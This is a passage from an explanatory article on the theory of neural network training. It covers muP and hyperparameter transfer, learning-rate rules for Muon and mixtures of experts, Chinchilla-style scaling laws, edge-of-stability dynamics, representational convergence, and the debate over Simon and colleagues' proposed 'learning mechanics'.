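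The changes that training makes do not cancel. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, in a direction that depends on the sign of its input. When the same input or a similar one comes along, all the changes push the output the same way:

$$|\Delta\,\text{output}| \approx \sum_{j=1}^{n}\eta\,|x_j| \approx \eta\,n$$

The learning rate must shrink as $1/n$ for one training step to change the output by the same amount at every width $n$. At a width of 256 and a learning rate of 0.01, one step changes the output by about 2.6. At a width of 4,096, the same rate would change it by about 41. Maximal update parametrization (muP) divides the rate by 16, to 0.000625, which brings the change back to about 2.6.

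Other layers need other rules. The table starts every layer at 0.01 for comparison.

| Weights | Initial size | Adam learning rate | At width 256 | At width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the input | constant | constant | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Between hidden layers | proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ | proportional to $1/n$ | 0.01 | 0.000625 |
| To the output | proportional to $1/n$ | proportional to $1/n$ | 0.01 | 0.000625 |

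The first row is constant because the number of pixels or possible tokens doesn't grow with the width. The output weights start extra small because training shifts the last hidden layer in directions that depend on those weights, so the products of the weights and the shifts add up too. Lowering a single learning rate for the whole network would keep a wide network stable, but its first layer would hardly learn.

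The argument behind muP assumes wide layers and updates that align with their inputs. It doesn't depend on whether the network processes images or text, or on how its layers are arranged. The transformer required one extra rule, for attention. Attention normally divides the dot product of a query and a key of length $d$ by $\sqrt{d}$, which is right if the two are uncorrelated. Training makes them correlated, so muP divides by $d$ instead.

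Yang, Hu and colleagues tested the rules by tuning small models and copying the settings to large ones, including BERT, a 2018 Google language model trained to fill in missing words.

| Large model | Size of the small model | Loss with original settings | Loss with copied settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 110 million parameters | 13 million | 1.995 | 1.970 |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | 1.731 | 1.683 |
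| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | 2.03 | 1.98 |

For GPT-3, the small model had a width of 256 and the large one 4,096. The search for good settings used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. The large model then performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model twice its size. *Tensor Programs V* acknowledges flaws in this comparison. The retrained baseline handled token positions differently by mistake, and the new model used more precise arithmetic. The BERT results are clearer. When the team copied settings to either BERT model without muP, training diverged.

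The rules have limits that were known from the start. They don't cover weight decay and other settings that control overfitting, because the right amount depends on the data as well as the model. They may also be insufficient for fine-tuning on small data sets. The theory describes infinite width and doesn't explain why the best learning rate has nearly settled at a width of 256, where the loss is still far from what a wider model achieves. If both settled at the same width, copying settings from a small model to a large one would be useless, since nobody would need the large model. Simon and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 suggesting that a few statistics of the network settle quickly and largely determine the best settings, but they consider this only a step towards an explanation.

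### Depth, new optimizers and mixtures of experts

The original derivation of muP tracked the features of an infinitely wide network with an elaborate formalism called tensor programs. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, replaced it with elementary linear algebra. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a list of numbers. They showed that muP amounts to one condition on every weight matrix $W$ and every update $\Delta W$:

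$$\|W\| \;\text{and}\; \|\Delta W\| \;\propto\; \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs. The condition doesn't mention the optimizer, so theorists can work out the learning rate for a new one. Muon makes each update about equally strong in all directions, so the norm of the update is simply the learning rate. A matrix between two hidden layers of equal width has $n_{\text{out}} = n_{\text{in}}$, and its learning rate should therefore stay the same as the network grows. In the example it remains 0.01 at a width of 4,096. A developer who applied Adam's rule to Muon would use a rate 16 times too small.

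Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found that several large studies of Muon contained this mistake or a similar one. One of them reported that Muon trained models twice as fast as AdamW, the usual version of Adam. A separate study compared Muon with a well-tuned AdamW and found an advantage of at most 1.4 times, which shrank to 1.1 for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Using the correct rules, Qiu and colleagues measured an advantage of about 1.4 times for Muon and two related optimizers from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew if the scaling was incorrect.

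They also found that the best learning rate can still drift at realistic widths, and that limiting the spectral norm of each update directly reduces the drift. The original rules left out weight decay. For every optimizer, setting it proportional to 1/width, as Xiao had suggested earlier, worked nearly as well as the best value. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) addresses the further problem of keeping the spectral condition satisfied throughout training.

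In a residual network $L$ blocks deep, the blocks' contributions add up, so theorists multiply each one by $1/L^{\alpha}$. A 2023 extension of muP uses $\alpha = 0.5$, which lets the blocks learn more varied features. CompleteP, from 2025, uses $\alpha = 1$. With 100 blocks, the first rule divides each contribution by 10 and the second by 100. CompleteP did better on deep transformers, but Simon and colleagues think it is not yet clear which rule describes the more important limit.

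Extending muP to mixtures of experts took longer. A designer can enlarge such a model by adding experts, widening them, or changing how many of them process each token, and a rule for width alone doesn't cover these choices. In August 2025, *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) still called the extension an open challenge. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026), whose co-authors include Hanin, gave an analysis in January 2026 and tested it experimentally with two kinds of router. By May, *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) had proposed a different parametrization to replace muP for these models. Developers had used mixtures of experts in large language models for years by then, so the objection about changing designs partly holds here. But theorists could reuse the method of tracking the size of each update through the network, and only had to derive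 new rules with it.

### Scaling laws and their constants

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's loss falls as a power of the computation used to train it, of its size, and of the amount of data. If the exponent for computation is 0.05, ten times the computation lowers the loss by 11%. Qiu and colleagues note that with this exponent, even a 2% change in the loss corresponds to about 40% more or less computation.

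Kaplan's group also worked out how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text. With ten times the computation, they recommended a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), finding that size and data should grow equally, each by a factor of 3.2 for the same tenfold increase. In practice that means about 20 tokens per parameter. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used about the same computation but had four times as many parameters and much less training text.

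Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or only 1.7 tokens per parameter, so its training took about $3.2\times10^{23}$ operations. By Hoffmann's ratio, it would have been better to use the same number of operations to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

Hoffmann's group attributed the difference between its results and those of Kaplan's group to the schedule for lowering the learning rate during training. Kaplan's group had not adapted this schedule to the length of each run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. Later studies attributed much of the difference to how Kaplan's group had counted parameters and tuned its small models. The constants in a scaling law therefore depend on details of the training regime that are unrelated to the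 architecture.

Hoffmann's group summarised its results as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens, and $E$ is the loss that no model can avoid. The form is still in use, but the numbers have changed even for the original experiments. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula to data they had recovered from Hoffmann's published graphs, and $\beta$ rose from 0.28 to 0.37. With the first value, ten times the text shrinks the last term by 48%, and with the second by 57%.

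The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, also ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers usually have to consider both. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model of April 2024, with eight billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run.

The power law has held for recurrent networks, transformers and networks that predict molecular forces, though with different exponents. In reinforcement learning, success rates follow an S-shaped curve instead. Like the constants of the drag formula in NACA's catalogue of wing sections, the power law's constants come from fitting a curve to measurements and have to be measured again for a new design.

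Theorists have several explanations for the power law. One assumes that real data vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels or words. Suppose the data lie on a surface with $d$ dimensions and a network with $N$ parameters divides it into about $N$ cells, each with its own simple approximation. Each cell's width is then proportional to $N^{-1/d}$, so the error falls as a power of $N$, and more slowly when $d$ is large. For $d = 10$, a network with ten times as many parameters has cells only 21% narrower.

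Other accounts derive the law from the idea that a task consists of many skills of decreasing importance, or that a network must represent many features with a limited number of units. Simon and colleagues conclude that no theory can yet predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings, though they see a start in recent work by Cagnetta, one of the theorists behind the random hierarchy model. Such a theory would have to show how the exponent depends on the data and, to some extent, on the architecture and optimizer.

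### Curvature at the edge of stability

Deep networks don't have the bowl-shaped loss surface that convex optimization assumes, but one of its step-size rules predicts a number that appears when they train. In a bowl with curvature $s$, the loss at distance $x$ from the bottom is $\tfrac{1}{2}sx^2$. A step of gradient descent changes the position from $x$ to

$$x - \eta s x = (1-\eta s)\,x$$

If the curvature $s$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the factor $1 - \eta s$ is below −1, and each step lands on the other side of the bowl, higher up than before. For a learning rate of 0.01, the limit on the curvature is 200. With a curvature of 150, each step halves the distance to the minimum. With a curvature of 210, the factor is −1.1, and after ten steps the distance has grown to about 2.6 times its original size.

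In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Jeremy Cohen and colleagues tracked a network's sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss surface in the direction where it curves most. They used full-batch gradient descent, in which each step uses all the training examples. In several architectures, the sharpness rose during training until it reached about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, then stayed near that value while the loss kept falling. Training therefore found a region whose curvature matched the chosen learning rate, whereas in the classical theory an engineer measures the curvature first and chooses a learning rate to fit.

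A small change to the bowl shows why training doesn't diverge. Suppose gradient descent can also adjust the curvature $s$, as if the bowl were a valley that widens further along. The slope of the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}sx^2$ with respect to $s$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, so each step also lowers $s$ by $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta x^2$. The wider the bounces across the valley, the faster training moves towards its flatter part. Once the curvature drops below $2/\eta$, the bounces die down and the curvature can rise again. Alex Damian and colleagues worked out a general version of this mechanism in 2022.

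Cohen and colleagues then removed the bounces from the description altogether. If the bounces have an average squared size of $\sigma^2$, the average loss across the valley is

$$L + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 S$$

where $L$ is the loss at the middle of the valley and $S$ is the sharpness. Training therefore behaves, on average, like a smooth downhill movement on the loss plus a penalty for sharpness, with $\sigma^2$ just large enough to hold the sharpness at $2/\eta$. In 2025 they published such "central flows" for several optimizers. According to Simon and colleagues, who include Cohen, these closely match the paths of realistic networks in full-batch training.

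This result carried over across architectures because it depends mainly on how gradient steps behave on a curved surface. It is limited to full-batch training, but developers train language models on small batches, and theorists have comparable descriptions of that noisier process only for special cases. They also can't fully explain why sharpness rises. They have proofs for networks without nonlinear functions, and Simon offered what he called personal hunches about the rest in an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research. When the interviewer asked how a practitioner could use the result to choose a learning rate, he said this was hard to answer because so many other things affect the choice.

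### Similar representations in different networks

If different architectures learn much the same thing from the same data, a theory of what they learn could outlast any one of them. Two networks may represent an image with lists of numbers of different lengths, so researchers can't compare the lists directly, but they can compare which inputs each network represents similarly. For example, they can find a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in each network and count how many appear in both sets.

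*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, applied this method to vision models, which received pictures, and language models, which received the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models, and the agreement was stronger for larger vision models. Huh and colleagues proposed that models trained on enough varied data converge on a shared description of the world. But the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they left open whether this was strong or weak.

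Results also depend on how researchers measure similarity. Suppose one network places three inputs at 0, 1 and 10 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 2.5. Each input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so a measure based on nearest neighbours shows perfect agreement. A measure based on distances shows a difference, because the third input is much closer to the others in the second network. According to Simon and colleagues, Fabian Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that the apparent convergence depends crucially on this choice. Kunin, the other lead author of Simon's paper, warned in the Imbue interview that quite dissimilar things can look similar in high dimensions. Simon expected convergence under some definitions of similarity but not others.

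Other evidence for convergence comes from comparing what networks produce rather than how they represent it. Diffusion models with different architectures can turn the same noise into nearly identical pictures, and convolutional networks can match transformers on images when both get similar data and computation. These results suggest that the data determine much of what a network produces, which would favour theories of data such as the random hierarchy model. No theory yet specifies which networks should converge, or how closely.

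### The argument over "learning mechanics"

In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors presented these results as parts of an emerging theory they call learning mechanics. They compare it to the branches of physics that describe motion. The theory would predict coarse quantities of training, such as averages, rather than the role of each parameter, and experiments would test its predictions.

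Much of this programme relies on what Simon and colleagues call the discretization hypothesis, which holds that a real network is a coarse approximation to an ideal network with infinite width and depth. Engineers make a similar approximation when they simulate flowing water by dividing it into a grid, and a finer grid gives a better answer. If the hypothesis is right, a theory of the ideal network would apply to every large enough version of it. Simon and colleagues say that the hypothesis is unproven and that a benefit of finite size that nobody could get in any other way would refute it.

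They answer five objections: that researchers have looked for a theory for decades without success, that existing theory covers only very simple networks, that low-level theory may miss the high-level behaviour that matters, that the field may need a theory of data instead, and that AI systems may come to understand themselves before people do. They reply, for example, that deep learning's practical success is recent, that major sciences took decades to develop, and that partial theories already help with scaling, optimizers and data attribution.

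The rapid replacement of designs is not among the five, but Simon comes close to answering it in the Imbue interview. He says that a science of large models was harder while people were still working out how to train them, and that methods have now largely converged. His case is good for pretraining, where developers have kept the transformer's general plan and next-token prediction. He is less convincing about the rest of the field. Since about 2024, attention layers have changed quickly, some leading developers have switched from Adam to Muon, and reinforcement learning has become routine.

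In *Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the reviewer welcomed the paper but found its evidence of usefulness weak. The reviewer argued that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts people already knew. The reviewer accepted muP as the notable exception, but argued that people could have found its rules by experiment or with toy models. After talking to deep learning engineers, the reviewer also concluded that academic theories of this kind had not helped them with large language models.

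The point about toy models is partly right. The argument about a single unit given earlier takes a few lines, and Simon himself co-wrote the elementary derivation of 2023. But the theory of infinite width came first. Yang and Hu used it to derive muP in 2021, and the short versions followed once people knew what to look for. Plausible shortcuts can also fail. Qiu and colleagues showed that the heuristics several teams had used to scale Muon's learning rate were wrong. They suspect that inconsistent choices of hyperparameters are the main reason studies disagree about Muon's advantage, although differences between the experiments make this hard to confirm. A simple derivation also helps when designs change, because it has fewer assumptions that a new design could break.

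Simon and the reviewer disagree about how much this theory is used in practice. Simon says in the interview that muP "was used a lot around the GPT-4, GPT-5 era" and has since become part of how people think about scaling. The reviewer's engineers report little use of such theory. Neither side offers documents, and the companies rarely publish how they choose learning rates for their largest models. The two may disagree partly because they define theory differently. Simon counts the work of the laboratories' own scaling teams, who fit exponents to experiments, as an early form of theory, so by his definition scaling laws alone make theory central to the industry. The reviewer means theory from academic research.

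One commenter interpreted the same record differently, arguing that deep learning theory has succeeded with properties that don't depend on the details of a system. Any large collection of molecules behaves like a gas under the right conditions, for example, but the strength of a piece of metal depends on the particular sample. In this view, the theory's trouble with the most capable language models suggests that their abilities come from structure in the data, which theorists have barely described. The results that survived fit this view, since the size of an update, the average loss and the sharpness are all coarse quantities that don't indicate whether a model can write a proof.

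The reviewer was not persuaded that a theory of data would do better. Theorists already had sophisticated mathematics in 2016, and the random-label experiment had already shown that an explanation of generalization must refer to what the network is trained to learn. The learning method matters too, because no amount of data produces generalization without a system that can learn from it. The reviewer gave more credit to simple models of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. These models led to sparse autoencoders, which pick out individual features and which, according to the reviewer, at least one leading laboratory uses in production.
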